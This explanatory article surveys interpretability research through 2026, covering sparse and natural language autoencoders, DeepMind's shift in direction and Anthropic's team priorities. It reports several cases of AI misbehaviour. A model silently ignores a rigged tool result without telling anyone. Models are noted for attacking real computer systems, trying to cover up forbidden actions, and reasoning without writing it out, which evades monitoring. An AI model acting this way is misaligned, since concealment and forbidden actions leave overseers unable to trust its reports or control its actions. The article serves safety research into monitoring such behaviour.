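Autoencoders were more useful in a case from the 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers asked the model an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their new method to form the hypothesis that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to an output, similar to what Marks and colleagues did in 2024. A latent for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it contributed more to the answer than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

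By June 2026, Anthropic called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers typically start from a conversation where a model did something worrying and look for important latents that were active, such as one for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use those latents as probes to monitor other conversations, or trace where the behaviour came from.

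This is good evidence that people who could use other tools find autoencoders helpful, but weaker evidence that autoencoders are better than those tools, because a safety assessment is not a controlled comparison. In the arithmetic case, the autoencoder confirmed a hypothesis that came from another method.

### Where the main teams stand now

Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on specific safety problems, measuring progress by results on concrete tasks. Its researchers now start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and design more complex ones only if those fail. They still consider autoencoders powerful for discovery, but when they already know what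 they want to study, they think it is better to build a dataset for it.

The team called its reliance on reconstruction and sparsity in 2024 one of its "significant tactical errors" and said it had learned far more from the disappointing results on probing and unlearning.

Anthropic has kept using sparse autoencoders while developing alternatives. Its natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, also learns by reconstructing activations, but it represents them as text instead of a sparse list of latents. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a written explanation, and another turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Both copies are trained to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations with explanations of under 500 tokens.

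The main attraction of natural language autoencoders is that anyone can read their output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and similar tools have taught the company a great deal, but that their output is still complex. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the written explanations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

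The explanations also contain false statements. One explanation for a text on Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur over several tokens more than those that appear once. They also compared the explanations with sparse autoencoder latents and found that the two generally agreed.

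The Anthropic notes of June 2026 described an attempt to make sparse autoencoders less work to use. An ordinary dictionary gives a separate set of active latents for every token, so if 100 are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 values to look through, many of them about grammar or particular words. The researchers instead averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages, which would reduce the same reply to 100 values.

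A test on Qwen 2.5 7B used a conversation in which the assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents in the ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new latents 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. The new latents were worse for picking out a given turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary ones, because ordinary latents often capture the turn's exact words.

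Anthropic is developing other ways to read activations. In October, it described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It had found these components mainly through dictionary learning. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

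One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of its recent effort into these investigations, which often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted.
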